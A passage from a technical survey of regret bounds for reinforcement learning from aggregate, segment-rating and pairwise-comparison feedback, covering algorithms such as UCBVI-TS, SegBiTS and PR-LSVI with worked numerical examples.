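The expected sum of transition bonuses under a policy π is φ̄(π)·b, which is linear in the visit counts, so a planner can treat the bonuses as extra reward. The uncertainty about the policy's total reward, β·w(π), isn't linear in the visit counts, which made the optimistic search so hard.

The reward uncertainty could be put into the same form by giving each pair a reward bonus of β times the width of that pair alone, but these bonuses can be far too large and stay that way. Dynamic programming could handle them, and they would make the agent optimistic, because by the triangle inequality they add up to at least β·w(π).

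In the toy problem, after 100 episodes of going once left and once right, the width of the sum (1, 1) was 0.10, while the widths of left alone and right alone were each 0.71. Separate bonuses would therefore add up to 1.42β, even though the total is already well estimated. Repeating the trajectory barely reduces these bonuses because it never shows how the total splits between left and right. In a larger problem, an agent could keep choosing a mediocre route for a bonus that never shrinks to zero.

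Liu and colleagues describe the same dilemma for linear MDPs. A bonus for each step doesn't match a covariance matrix built from totals, so the regret analysis may give no finite bound. A bonus for a whole segment depends on the history, so it doesn't fit into step-by-step planning.

Noise avoids the dilemma because it is correlated across pairs, so it nearly cancels in a total that the agent has already learned. The planner doesn't have to account for the correlation, because it just receives one number per pair and adds them up.

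### The bonus preserves the chance of optimism

With known transitions, the proof relied on a constant probability that the best sampled value exceeds the true best value V(π*). An error in the estimated transitions P̄ could break this guarantee. If π* has a lower value under P̄ than under the true transitions, the reward noise would have to make up for that difference as well.

Efroni and colleagues rule this out with the value difference lemma, which compares the value of one policy in two decision processes. Apply it to π*, once in the estimated model with reward θ̃ and once in the real environment with reward θ*. The difference φ̄(π*)·θ̃ − V(π*) is the expected sum, over the steps of an episode in the estimated model, of

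[θ̂ + ξ − θ*](s, a) + b(s, a) + [the average of V* over next states under P̄, minus its average under P].

Here V* is the true optimal value of the remaining steps. Its average under P̄ is just the average of V* over the next states that the agent has observed after (s, a). V* lies between 0 and H, so a standard concentration inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the error in this average at no more than b(s, a), with high probability for all pairs, steps and episodes at once. The bonus therefore covers the transition error at every step, and

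φ̄(π*)·θ̃ − V(π*) ≥ φ̄(π*)·(θ̂ + ξ − θ*).

Only reward errors remain on the right-hand side. The agent computes P̄ before it draws the noise, so φ̄(π*) is a fixed vector and the argument for known transitions applies to it. The noise is still wide enough to offset the estimation error with probability at least 0.12.

The bonus has to cover the error for only one function, V*, so it can be about √S times smaller than a bonus that covers every possible value function. The agent can set the bonus without knowing V*, because the bonus's size depends only on the range of V*.

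### Where the extra regret comes from

When SA is at least H, the regret of UCBVI-TS is at most of order

S²A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K

with probability at least 1 − δ, up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with K. With known transitions the bound was (SA)^(3/2)·H√K, so learning the transitions multiplies it by √(SH). For 10 states and 20 steps that is a factor of about 14.

The bonus is not to blame. The bonuses collected over all episodes add up to only order H√(SAHK). The increase comes from a mismatch between the visits that the agent plans and the visits that it makes. The loss in an episode now depends on the width of φ̄(π_k), the visits predicted by the estimated model, while only real visits shrink the widths. Because λ = H, the proof can bound the difference:

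width of φ̄(π_k) ≤ w(π_k) + (1/√H)·‖φ̄(π_k) − φ(π_k)‖₁,

where the last norm adds up the absolute errors in the predicted visit counts. The w(π_k) part leads back to the old bound. The error part is larger, and its size is a product of four factors:

- **SA.** The loss is the width times a multiplier of order SA√H, and the 1/√H above cancels the √H. Half of this factor, √(SA), is the length of the noise vector, so it is the price of sampling instead of optimism.
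- **H.** One wrongly predicted transition can put the agent in the wrong place for the rest of the episode, which changes up to H visits.
- **√S.** The error in an estimated distribution over S next states, summed over those states, is about √(S/n(s, a)). The proof can't rely on the single function V* here, because it needs the visit counts of whatever policy the agent happens to choose.
- **√(SAHK).** This is the order of the sum of 1/√n(s, a) over every step of every episode.

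Multiplying them gives S²A^(3/2)·H^(3/2)·√K. If SA is smaller than H, the transition bonus contributes more through the same mismatch, and the leading term becomes SH(SA + H)√(AHK).

Efroni and colleagues note that an optimistic algorithm analyzed the same way would also have the extra √S factor and would still be hard to compute. They leave open whether a better method can avoid this factor.

The bound is a very weak guarantee for real problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes informative only after S⁴A³H episodes. With 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, that is 12.8 million episodes, compared with 64,000 when the transitions are known.

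### The cost of an episode

The table lists how much computation each operation takes, up to constants, according to Efroni and colleagues. The last column uses the same example.

| Operation | Order of cost | S = 10, A = 4, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Update Σ⁻¹ after a new trajectory | (SA)² | 1,600 |
| Compute the reward estimate θ̂ | (SA)² | 1,600 |
| Compute Σ^(−1/2) to generate the noise | (SA)³ | 64,000 |
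| Plan by dynamic programming | S²AH | 8,000 |

Updating the inverse takes little computation because one trajectory changes Σ by a single outer product, so the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse from the old one. The matrix root has no such shortcut in the paper's account and needs a full decomposition, which requires eight times as much computation as planning in this example.

Their remedy is to update the matrix rarely. The agent keeps two versions of Σ. The current version includes every trajectory so far. The working version, which the agent uses for the reward estimate and the noise, stays frozen until

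det(current Σ) > (1 + C)·det(working Σ),

where C > 0 is a constant chosen in advance. Then the agent copies the current version into the working one and computes a new root. The determinant is a natural thing to test because the volume of the region of plausible rewards is proportional to 1/√det Σ (for a given confidence radius). With C = 1, the agent waits until the new data would shrink that volume by a factor of about 1.4.

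The test takes little computation because a trajectory with visit counts φ multiplies the determinant by 1 + φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, which the agent can compute from the inverse it already maintains. Between updates, the agent still uses the stored root to draw fresh noise in every episode, and it still refreshes the transition estimate and the bonus.

The number of updates is small because the determinant can't grow very fast. It starts at λ^(SA), and after K episodes it is at most (λ + KH²/(SA))^(SA). Each update multiplies the determinant of the working matrix by more than 1 + C. Taking logarithms gives

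number of updates ≤ SA/log(1 + C) · log(1 + KH²/(λSA)).

For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 100,000 episodes, λ = 20 and C = 1, this is

40/0.693 · log(1 + 40,000,000/800) = 57.7 · 10.82 ≈ 624.

The agent computes at most 624 matrix roots instead of 100,000. This takes about 40 million operations, an average of 400 per episode, instead of 6.4 billion. Planning then becomes the step that takes the most computation.

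Infrequent updates add little regret. Each width computed from the frozen matrix is at most √(1 + C) times the width from the current matrix. In the bound, this factor affects only the (SA)^(3/2)·H√K term, which would otherwise be √(SH) times smaller than the leading term. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the whole bound in the example rises by about 3% with C = 1 and only about doubles even with C = 199, which allows at most 81 updates.

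The agent could also avoid the cubic computation, because noise with the right covariance doesn't require the symmetric root Σ^(−1/2). It could store a triangular factor L with Σ = LLᵀ and update it after each trajectory by a standard method, using on the order of (SA)² operations. It could then solve Lᵀξ = vζ for the noise ξ, where ζ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. Rare updating would then save much less computation.

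### Later results for scores

A table with one entry per state is impractical when there are millions of states. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends the combination of noise and bonus to linear MDPs. Its main algorithm, RE-LSVI, fits the rewards to total scores by least squares and perturbs them with normal noise. The transition bonus is a constant times the width of the state-action pair's own feature vector, measured using a matrix built from single steps. In a tabular problem, that width is about 1/√n(s, a), so the bonus has the same form as in UCBVI-TS.

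In each episode, RE-LSVI draws a number of noise vectors proportional to log(K/δ), plans once with each, and follows the plan with the highest estimated value. A single draw is optimistic with probability at least 1/9, so the chance that all m draws fail is at most (8/9)^m, which is less than e^(−m/9). With 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, 131 draws per episode are enough to make the agent optimistic in every episode with 95% probability, provided the confidence bounds hold. The proof can then follow the simpler argument for optimistic algorithms and doesn't need an independent copy of the noise. It still has to bound the noise for every policy at once, so the extra regret from sampling remains in the bound.

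The estimated transition model was the harder problem. In a linear MDP, least squares can produce "probabilities" that are negative or add up to more than 1, and errors can then grow exponentially as the planner works backwards. Algorithms that observe every reward prevent this by clipping estimated values to the range from 0 to H. With total scores, this clipping creates a bias, because the noise terms at different steps are supposed to cancel, and clipping removes the negative values while keeping the positive ones. Cassel and colleagues use a much wider range that is symmetric around zero, which stops the growth without disturbing the cancellation.

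RE-LSVI is computationally efficient, requiring about as much computation as standard least-squares value iteration multiplied by the number of draws. Neither its running time nor its regret depends on the number of states. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁷K) for d features. Liu and colleagues later combined sampled rewards with optimistic value iteration in a similar way. With total scores and a fixed range of rewards, their bound is of order d^(5/2)·H²√K, which is lower by a factor of H^(3/2). Part of the difference is that Liu and colleagues assume the same reward function at every step, while Cassel and colleagues allow H different ones.

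Cassel and colleagues' other algorithm, REPO, improves a policy gradually instead of planning from scratch. Efroni and colleagues had warned that plain policy-gradient methods can need a number of episodes exponential in H when exploration is hard, and had conjectured that an exploration bonus would fix this. REPO was the first policy optimisation method with a regret guarantee for total scores. In linear MDPs its regret is of order √(d⁵H⁹K), and it needs a comparable amount of computation to RE-LSVI. REPO also uses noise for the transitions. Random bonuses are typically larger than deterministic ones by a factor of √d, which is a good reason to use noise only for the rewards, as UCBVI-TS and RE-LSVI do. In REPO, the noise more than makes up for this by keeping the set of possible policies simple.

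Lancewicki and Mansour compare regret bounds for tabular problems in which rewards and transitions may differ from step to step. UCBVI-TS and the tabular version of REPO both have regret of order √(H⁷S⁴A³K). Their own policy optimisation method achieves √(H⁶S²AK), which is lower by a factor of SA√H, even though the method allows an adversary to change the losses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, prove a much stronger regret bound when the rewards are not adversarial. It is of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, once K is large enough. They obtain it by using a tighter confidence region for the rewards and a reference transition model that guides exploration.

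An agent that sees every reward can achieve the same rate. In that easier setting, √(SAH³K) is the best possible order, and Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, recently reached it without extra logarithmic factors for large K. In the long run, seeing only total scores therefore adds almost nothing to an agent's regret. Efroni and colleagues left open whether the structure of visit vectors allows a lower rate than SA√(HK), the best for general linear bandits. The result for total scores shows that it does for large K, at least when SA is larger than H².

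It is less clear that an agent could run this algorithm on a large problem. Zhang and colleagues do not claim computational efficiency in their abstract, and Liu and colleagues, who call Cassel and colleagues' algorithms computationally efficient, mention only this one's regret. If the algorithm has to search its whole confidence region for the best policy, it faces the same kind of hard problem that led Efroni and colleagues to use noise. Du and colleagues' E-LinUCB, which improves the bound for known transitions by a factor of √H, does require that search because it maximises the estimated value plus the width of the whole policy.

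## Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on segments: the SegBiTS algorithm

Efroni and colleagues left open whether an agent could still learn if it saw only an answer whose probability depends on the total reward, and not the total itself. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies this question for the logistic link. The agent gets one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per episode and tries to collect as many thumbs-ups as possible.

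### Maximising the chance of a thumbs-up

With that goal, the best action can depend on the reward earned so far in the episode. Suppose the last decision is between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble worth +2 or −2 with equal chance. With a running total of 3, the agent gets a thumbs-up 95% of the time if it plays safe and 86% if it gambles. With a running total of −3, the figures are 5% and 14%, so it should gamble. The agent may be in the same state both times, so a policy that depends only on the state and the step can't choose the best action in both cases.

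Chatterji and colleagues first give an optimistic algorithm. It fits a logistic model to past ratings, adds a bonus to the predicted approval of every possible trajectory, and adds another at each step for uncertainty about the transitions. It then picks the history-dependent policy with the highest average total. Its regret over N episodes grows like √N, but they do not guarantee that an agent can compute the policy efficiently. Dynamic programming over complete histories would find this policy, but with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps there are about five trillion histories at the last step alone.

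The second algorithm is tractable under stronger assumptions. Features must add up over the steps, features from different steps must be orthogonal, and for every direction in feature space, some policy must move a fixed distance that way on average. The algorithm gives each step its own bonus. The past then matters only through a few running totals, and an approximate dynamic program finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

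Separate bonuses for each step can stay large indefinitely, as the example of going once left and once right showed. To prevent this, the agent plays a mixture of exploratory policies with probability 1/t^(1/3) in episode t, or in about 3,200 of the first 100,000 episodes. The regret over N episodes grows like N^(2/3) instead of √N.

### Inferring the reward instead

Du and colleagues avoid this trade-off by changing the goal. Their agent maximises the underlying reward, so the best policy needs only the state and the step. (Their regret measures lost reward rather than lost thumbs-ups, so the two sets of bounds aren't directly comparable.)

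In the SegBiTS setting, each H-step episode consists of m segments of equal length, and the agent gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment. With m = 1 it gets one rating per episode, and with m = H it gets one per step. Rewards lie between −r and r.

Their algorithm for known transitions is SegBiTS. In each episode the agent does the following:

1. It computes θ̂, the penalised maximum likelihood estimate, from all past segments and their ratings.
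2. It computes Σ = αλI + (sum over past segments of φφᵀ), where φ counts the visits within one segment.
3. It draws a noise vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance αν²Σ⁻¹.
4. It plans with θ̃ = θ̂ + ξ as the reward, plays the resulting policy, and records the trajectory and the m ratings.

SegBiTS follows almost the same procedure as the algorithm for total scores, but it uses a logistic fit instead of least squares, and two new constants set the size of the noise. The constant α allows for ratings that provide very little information, and ν bounds the error of the logistic fit.

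### How little a rating can reveal

The slope of the sigmoid is

sigmoid′(x) = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))² = 1/(e^x + 2 + e^(−x)).

It is 1/4 at x = 0 and falls off in both directions. At x = 5 it is only about 1/150.

The slope of the sigmoid determines how informative a rating is. If the total reward of a segment changes by a small amount Δ, the probability p of a thumbs-up changes by Δ times the slope. The variance of the rating is p(1 − p), which for the sigmoid equals the slope. The usual measure of information is the squared change in probability divided by the variance, which here is Δ² times the slope. A rating of a segment with total reward 5 therefore carries about 1/38 as much information as a rating of a segment with total reward 0.

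A segment of H/m steps has a total between −Hr/m and Hr/m. The inverse slope is largest at the ends of this range, so it is never more than

α = exp(Hr/m) + exp(−Hr/m) + 2.

If the agent knew θ*, it could weight each past segment by the slope at its true total. This would give the matrix

Λ = λI + sum over segments of sigmoid′(φ·θ*)·φφᵀ.

Because θ* is unknown, SegBiTS counts every segment fully in Σ and then divides by α, as if every rating came from the flattest part of the curve. No slope is below 1/α, so Σ/α never overstates what the agent has learned, though it may greatly understate it if most segments have totals near zero.

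### From the logistic fit to the noise scale

Least squares has an explicit solution, which makes its error easy to bound. The logistic fit has none, so the proof starts from the fact that the derivative is zero at the maximum. Write

g(θ) = λθ + sum over segments of sigmoid(φ·θ)·φ.

Setting the derivative to zero gives g(θ̂) = sum of yφ, where y is the rating, and therefore

g(θ̂) − g(θ*) = sum over segments of [y − sigmoid(φ·θ*)]·φ − λθ*.

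The right-hand side contains only the randomness of the ratings and the effect of the penalty. With high probability, its length, measured using Λ⁻¹, is at most

ω = √λ·(r√(SA) + ½) + (SA/√λ)·log(…),

where the logarithm grows slowly with the number of episodes.

This bounds the error in g, but the agent needs a bound on the error in θ. The two errors are related through the average slope of the sigmoid between the true total and the estimated total. If the estimate is far off, this average could be much lower than the slope at the true total, and a small error in g could correspond to a large error in θ.

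A property called self-concordance limits this problem. For the sigmoid, it means that the slope changes at a rate no greater than the slope itself. It follows that

average slope between x and x′ ≥ sigmoid′(x)/(1 + |x − x′|).

Between 0 and 4, for example, the slope falls from 0.25 to 0.018. Its average over that interval is 0.12, and the inequality guarantees at least 0.05. The guarantee weakens only in proportion to the distance, while the slope falls exponentially.

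The distance |x − x′| is the prediction error, which is what the proof is trying to bound. Substituting the inequality therefore gives a quadratic inequality with the error on both sides. Solving it gives the noise scale. With L = H/m for the length of a segment,

ν = (√λ/L)·[1 + Lr√(SA) + (L/√λ)·√(1 + Lr√(SA))·ω + (L²/λ)·ω²]^(3/2).

The exponent 3/2 arises because the square bracket enters the proof twice. It appears in full in the bound on the error in g, and under a square root when the proof replaces the average slopes with the slopes at the true totals. Replacing Λ with Σ/α then adds a factor of √α, and the final bound is

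|φ·θ̂ − φ·θ*| ≤ √α·ν·√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) for every φ.

The right-hand side is also the standard deviation of the noise in the direction φ. Therefore, as in the proof for total scores, the best policy's sampled value exceeds its true value with probability at least 0.12, and the rest of that proof applies here too.

Chatterji et al. and Du et al. both adapted the radius from work by Russac et al. on logistic bandits. This radius applies directly to the penalised estimate, which is easy to compute. Earlier methods first had to project the estimate onto a ball, a non-convex problem that may be intractable.

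The radius is extremely conservative. In the toy problem, the agent had four rated episodes of going left twice and one of going right twice. With r = 1 and λ = 1, α is about 9.5. Without ν, the noise would have standard deviations of 0.61 for left and 0.84 for right, slightly more than the Laplace approximation's 0.48 and 0.75. But for δ = 0.05, the formula makes ν about 16,000. A larger λ reduces the noise, but its standard deviation is always at least about 66, while the rewards lie between −1 and 1.

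### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret of SegBiTS is at most

exp(Hr/2m)·ν·√(SA)·[√(Km·SA·max{H²/(mαλ), 1}) + H√(K/(αλ))].

The exponential factor comes from √α, which always lies between exp(Hr/2m) and twice that. Du and colleagues calculate that the other factors are of order S³A³H². They were interested in the exponential factor and did not try to make the polynomial ones tight.

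### Why no algorithm can avoid the exponential

Du and colleagues construct a family of problems in which every algorithm must have exponentially large regret, so the exponential factor in the upper bound is not due to a crude algorithm or proof.

The agent starts in one of n states, chosen at random. In each of these states, one hidden action earns r and leads to a good state, where every further step also earns r. The other actions earn (1 − ε)r and lead to a bad state, where every further step earns (1 − ε)r. Only the first action matters, and a wrong choice loses εHr.

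The right and wrong choices are hard to tell apart because both almost always get a thumbs-up. With H = 100, r = 0.5, m = 10 and ε = 0.1, each segment has a total reward of 5 after the right choice and 4.5 after a wrong one, so the probabilities of a thumbs-up are 99.3% and 98.9%.

The information formula gives the size of the effect. The segment totals differ by εHr/m, and there are m ratings, each with a slope of about 1/α. An episode therefore carries information of about

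m·(εHr/m)²/α = (εHr)²/(mα).

The agent has nA combinations of state and action to check in K episodes. It can't reliably find the right ones if K·(εHr)²/(mα) is much smaller than nA. Now choose ε so that the two are about equal, which makes the loss from a wrong choice, εHr, about √(nA·mα/K). The agent still chooses wrongly in a constant fraction of episodes. Its regret is therefore of order

K·√(nA·mα/K) = √(nA·mα·K) ≈ exp(Hr/2m)·√(SAmK).

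The theorem has a slightly smaller exponent, (½ − c)·Hr/m, where c can be any constant between 0 and ½. The constant c is there because the slope at the lower total is a little greater than 1/α. The bound applies once K is at least exp(Hr/m)·4SAm/(Hrc)². For 9 states, 5 actions, H = 100, r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, that is about 11,000 episodes with m = 10. With one rating per episode (m = 1), it is more than 10²² episodes, which no agent would reach.

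Whether the regret is exponentially large also depends on the agent's goal. A reward-maximising agent has exponentially large regret because a wrong choice loses it the full difference in reward, even though that difference barely affects the ratings. An agent that maximises thumbs-ups, as in Chatterji and colleagues' version, loses very little by choosing wrongly here, because the ratings are nearly the same. With m = 1, the same calculation gives it a regret of about √(SAK/α), which shrinks as the rewards grow.

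Liu and colleagues proved a sharper lower bound for linear MDPs in 2026. In their problems, an action is a list of d − 1 plus or minus signs, and its reward is r minus 2Δ for every sign that differs from a hidden list. Transitions are uniformly random whatever the agent does, so the agent only has to learn the signs. For r ≥ ½ and K large enough, they choose Δ so small that every segment total is within ½ of the maximum, Hr/m. Changing one hidden sign then barely changes the distribution of the ratings, even over all K episodes. The agent gets a constant fraction of the signs wrong, and its regret is of order

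exp(Hr/2m)·d√(Km).

This has the full exponent, without c. Because the totals are so close together, the slope varies by a factor of at most about 1.65 over the relevant range, which affects only the constant. For suitable λ, the upper bound for SegBiTS-d, the version of SegBiTS for d features, is larger by a factor of ν. The bounds have the same exponential factor but differ by a polynomial factor that can be large.

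### How many segments to use

The factor √(mα) in the calculation above shows how the number of segments affects regret. The table lists this factor and the exponential from the theorems for H = 100 and r = 0.5.

| Segments m | Largest segment total, Hr/m | exp(Hr/2m) | √(mα) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 148 | 332 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.2 | 38.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 16.9 |
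| 25 | 2 | 2.7 | 15.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.6 | 15.9 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 20.6 |

The first few cuts help a lot, but later ones can slow learning. Once segment totals are near zero, the slope is already close to its maximum of 1/4. Cutting a segment in half then halves the difference in reward behind each rating, while the rating stays about as random. Each rating carries about a quarter as much information, so twice as many ratings carry about half as much in total. By this calculation, the best segments have totals that can reach about 1.5, which gives roughly 32 segments in this example. More segments also require the person to give more ratings.

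Du and colleagues tested SegBiTS with these values of H and r. Their problem has 9 states and 5 actions. Four states are good and give a reward of 0.5 per step, four are bad and give −0.5, and the initial state gives 0. In every state, one action leads to a good state with probability 0.9, and each of the other four leads to a bad state with probability 0.9. They did 20 runs of 30,000 episodes for each of nine values of m between 1 and 100.

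Regret fell rapidly as m increased, and rose very steeply as m went from 20 down to 1. In the theorem, the exponential factor over that range goes from about 3.5 to e²⁵, or 7.2 × 10¹⁰. (The paper's discussion of the plot omits r, and so gives exp(2.5) and exp(50).)

The experimental results change in the direction the theory predicts, but they can't confirm an increase of that size. The best policy earns about 40 per episode and the worst about −40, so no agent could fall more than about 2.4 million short of the best policy over the whole run. The upper bound at m = 1 is far above that maximum.

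The steep rise may also be due more to SegBiTS than to the feedback. At m = 1, α is about 5 × 10²¹. The matrix Σ starts at αλ on the diagonal, and 30,000 episodes can add at most 3 × 10⁸ in any direction. Unless λ is below about 10⁻¹³, the noise therefore shrinks by practically nothing as data come in. Yet in this problem the best policy would nearly always get a thumbs-up and the worst a thumbs-down, unlike in the lower bound's problems, where good and bad choices get the same rating.

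The test also probably didn't use the noise that the theorem prescribes. With one rating per step and visits spread evenly over the state-action pairs, the prescribed noise on each reward would still have a standard deviation of about 40 after all 30,000 episodes, even with the most favourable λ. An agent with that much noise couldn't distinguish 0.5 from −0.5, so the clear improvement with m suggests that the test used much less noise.

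Liu and colleagues ran a similar test of SegBiTS-d, with 30 states, 6 actions, 24 steps, r = 0.1 and 20,000 episodes. Two actions in each state earned 0.1, and the other four earned nothing. Regret again fell substantially as m rose from 1 to 24. But over this range the exponential factor falls only from 3.3 to 1.05, and √(mα) rises from 3.6 to 9.8, so the flatness of the sigmoid can't fully explain the improvement. The noise scale ν may also contribute, since it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m² when λ is small.

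### Why segments hardly matter for summed scores

If the agent gets a noisy score for each segment instead of a yes-or-no rating, the number of segments has almost no effect. The score of a segment adds up the noise of H/m steps, so its variance is proportional to H/m. In the example with one right action in each start state, an episode then carries information of about

m·(εHr/m)²/(H/m) = ε²Hr².

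Here m cancels because shorter segments have both smaller differences in reward and less noise. A yes-or-no answer, however, doesn't become less random when the segment gets shorter.

Du and colleagues prove that with summed scores, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(SAHK) for any m. Their algorithm E-LinUCB has regret of order SA√(HK) for large K, up to logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of √(SA) of the lower bound, so the algorithm is near-optimal in H and m. With linear features, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds that match at order d√(HK), up to logarithmic factors.

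E-LinUCB begins by exploring with the mixture of policies that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the expected covariance matrix, a criterion known as E-optimal design. This mixture improves the estimate most in the direction where the data would otherwise be weakest. After enough such episodes, no trajectory has a width above 1. Widths could be as large as √H in Efroni and colleagues' analysis, so this limit reduces the regret by a factor of √H.

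After that, the agent follows the optimistic rule, which requires the hard search over whole policies. Du and colleagues call the algorithm computationally inefficient and say its main purpose is to show how regret depends on m. They tested it on a problem with only 3 states and 5 actions, for 1,000 episodes. Regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m, which is consistent with the logarithmic dependence in the bound.

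This test gives weak evidence about the algorithm as stated. The prescribed exploration phase lasts at least SA/γ² episodes, where γ = 1/10 is a rounding parameter. With 3 states and 5 actions, that is at least 1,500 episodes, longer than the whole test, so either the test used a shorter phase or the agent never reached the optimistic rule.

### Segments of unequal length

All of this assumes segments of equal length. A person rating a drive might prefer to cut it at natural points, such as the end of a parking manoeuvre, and some cuts might be more informative than others. Liu and colleagues study where to cut when ratings are yes-or-no and the transitions are known. In their version, the agent plays the whole episode, looks at the trajectory, decides where to cut it, and then receives the ratings.

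A single constant α works badly here, because it would treat every rating as if it came from the longest segment. Their algorithm, Uneq-SegBiTS-d, gives each segment its own weight instead. A segment of length ℓ has a total between −ℓr and ℓr, so its slope is at least sigmoid′(ℓr). The agent uses the matrix

Σ_U = λI + sum over past segments of sigmoid′(ℓr)·φφᵀ

and draws noise with covariance ν_U²·Σ_U⁻¹, where ν_U is a version of ν that depends on the longest segment so far. The other steps are the same as in SegBiTS-d.

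In the regret bound, each episode contributes the sum of 1/sigmoid′(ℓr) over its segments, under a square root. Each term grows exponentially with the segment length ℓ, so one long segment can outweigh all the others. With H = 100 and r = 0.5, four segments of 25 steps give a sum of about 1.1 million. One segment of 40 steps and three of 20 give about 485 million, which makes the square root 21 times larger, even though three of the four segments are shorter.

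More generally, 1/sigmoid′(ℓr) is convex in ℓ, so for a fixed number of segments the sum is smallest when all the lengths are equal. Equal lengths also minimize the sum of the squared lengths, which appears in the bound too. The features of the states and actions affect the bound only through logarithmic factors.

Liu and colleagues tested this in their 30-state problem with 4 and 6 segments per episode. Equal segments had the lowest regret, and regret generally rose as the lengths became more uneven, especially when one segment was very long. However, they used the same cuts in every episode for computational convenience, so they did not test an agent that chooses its cuts after seeing the trajectory.

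The theory doesn't settle whether unequal segments can help, because it compares upper bounds and the weight of a segment depends only on its length. Take a 10-step segment whose rewards alternate between 0.5 and −0.5. Its total is 0, so its rating is as informative as possible, with a slope of 1/4. Uneq-SegBiTS-d gives it a weight of only 1/150, because a segment of that length could total 5. An agent with a rough idea of the rewards could look for cuts that bring the totals close to zero, but neither the algorithm nor the bound would account for the more informative ratings. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could benefit from unequal segments.

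## Comparing two trajectories: the PR-LSVI algorithm and when to ask

An agent that learns from comparisons can fit a reward much as it would from ratings, using the difference x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₀) in place of φ(τ). But it has to choose two policies in every round, and both count towards its regret.

Comparisons also take up people's time. Wu and Sun point out that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model, learned from only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI (Preference-based and Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration), therefore decides in each round whether to ask a person to compare the two trajectories.

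### Searching over pairs of policies

Earlier algorithms for comparisons had good regret bounds, but nobody knew how to run them on more than tiny problems. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, assume a logistic link. When the agent knows the transitions, it does the following in each round:

1. It estimates θ̂ from the past answers.
2. It keeps every policy π that no rival clearly beats. This means that for every other policy π′, (φ(π) − φ(π′))·θ̂ + β·w(φ(π) − φ(π′)) ≥ 0, where w is the width as before, with Σ now summing over differences, and β is the confidence radius.
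3. Among the policies it has kept, it plays the two whose difference φ(π) − φ(π′) has the largest width.

With high probability, the agent keeps the best policy π*. For any other policy π it keeps, the confidence bound and the test in step 2 together limit the loss V(π*) − V(π) to 2β·w(φ(π*) − φ(π)). Since the agent could have played π* against π, this width is no larger than that of the pair it does play. The loss is therefore at most 2β times the width of the played pair, and comparing that pair shrinks its width. The regret over K rounds is therefore of order κd√K, up to logarithms and constants for the size of the features and rewards.

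*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to large state spaces and general preference models. It measures regret by how far the best policy's probability of beating the policies played exceeds one half. For linear models, the algorithm's regret is within a factor of √H of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

Steps 2 and 3 are the difficult ones. Step 2 tests every policy against all the others, and even a small table can have 10³⁰ policies. Step 3 requires the same kind of hard search as the optimistic rule for total scores, but over two policies at once. The agent also can't plan within the set of policies it has kept, because dynamic programming chooses one action at a time, and whether a policy belongs to the set depends on the whole policy.

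Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. They attribute this to feedback that can depend on the whole history, and suggest looking for an efficient algorithm in a more restricted setting. But Wu and Sun note that these methods remain intractable even in tabular problems where the reward is a sum over steps.

### PR-LSVI step by step

PR-LSVI works in a linear MDP with d features and step rewards between 0 and 1. The feature vector of a trajectory has length at most 1, and θ* has length at most B. In round k the agent does the following:

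1. It computes θ̂, the parameter of length at most B that makes the past answers most probable.
2. It draws θ̃ = θ̂ + ξ, where ξ is normal with covariance σ²Σ⁻¹ and Σ = I + (sum of xxᵀ over the comparisons it asked about).
3. It estimates future values by working backwards from the last step. At each step h it takes the transitions it has recorded at that step and regresses the value of the next state on φ(s, a). It then adds fresh normal noise to the regression coefficients, with covariance σ_P²Σ_h⁻¹. The matrix Σ_h sums over the single state-action pairs visited at step h.
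4. It sets the value of each action to φ(s, a)·θ̃ plus the noisy future value. For pairs it knows little about, it replaces the future value with H − h, the most that the remaining steps could earn.
5. It plays π_k, the policy that picks the action with the highest value in each state, and then plays the previous round's policy π_{k−1} again.
6. It asks for a comparison of the two trajectories only if two reward models drawn as in step 2 would disagree about their difference by more than a threshold ε, on average.

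The agent never lists policies or searches over pairs of them. With a logistic link, the fit in step 1 is a concave problem, so the running time is polynomial in d, H and the number of actions. Even for tabular problems, PR-LSVI was the first algorithm for comparisons to combine polynomial running time with worst-case regret that grows more slowly than K. Wu and Sun report no experiments, so the evidence for the algorithm is theoretical.

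Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of reward. In the toy problem, comparing left twice with right twice gives x = (2, −2). After 100 such comparisons, the width of (2, −2) has fallen from 2.83 to 0.10, but the width of (2, 2) is still 2.83. The draws therefore shift the rewards of left and right together by large amounts, which is harmless because it changes the total reward of every policy equally.

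### Why the agent replays its previous policy

Because the level is unknown, the proof can't compare the sampled value of a policy with its true value directly. It compares advantages over the previous policy instead. Let V̄ be the value that the agent's noisy plan gives to π_k, and let Ṽ be the value of π_{k−1} under the sampled reward and the true transitions. Then

V(π*) − V(π_k) = [(V(π*) − V(π_{k−1})) − (V̄ − Ṽ)] + [(V̄ − Ṽ) − (V(π_k) − V(π_{k−1}))].

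The first bracket is at most zero when the draw is optimistic, meaning the sampled advantage of π_k is at least the true advantage of π*. The second bracket is the error in the sampled advantage. Apart from transition errors, it depends on the width of φ(π_k) − φ(π_{k−1}), and comparing the two policies reduces that width.

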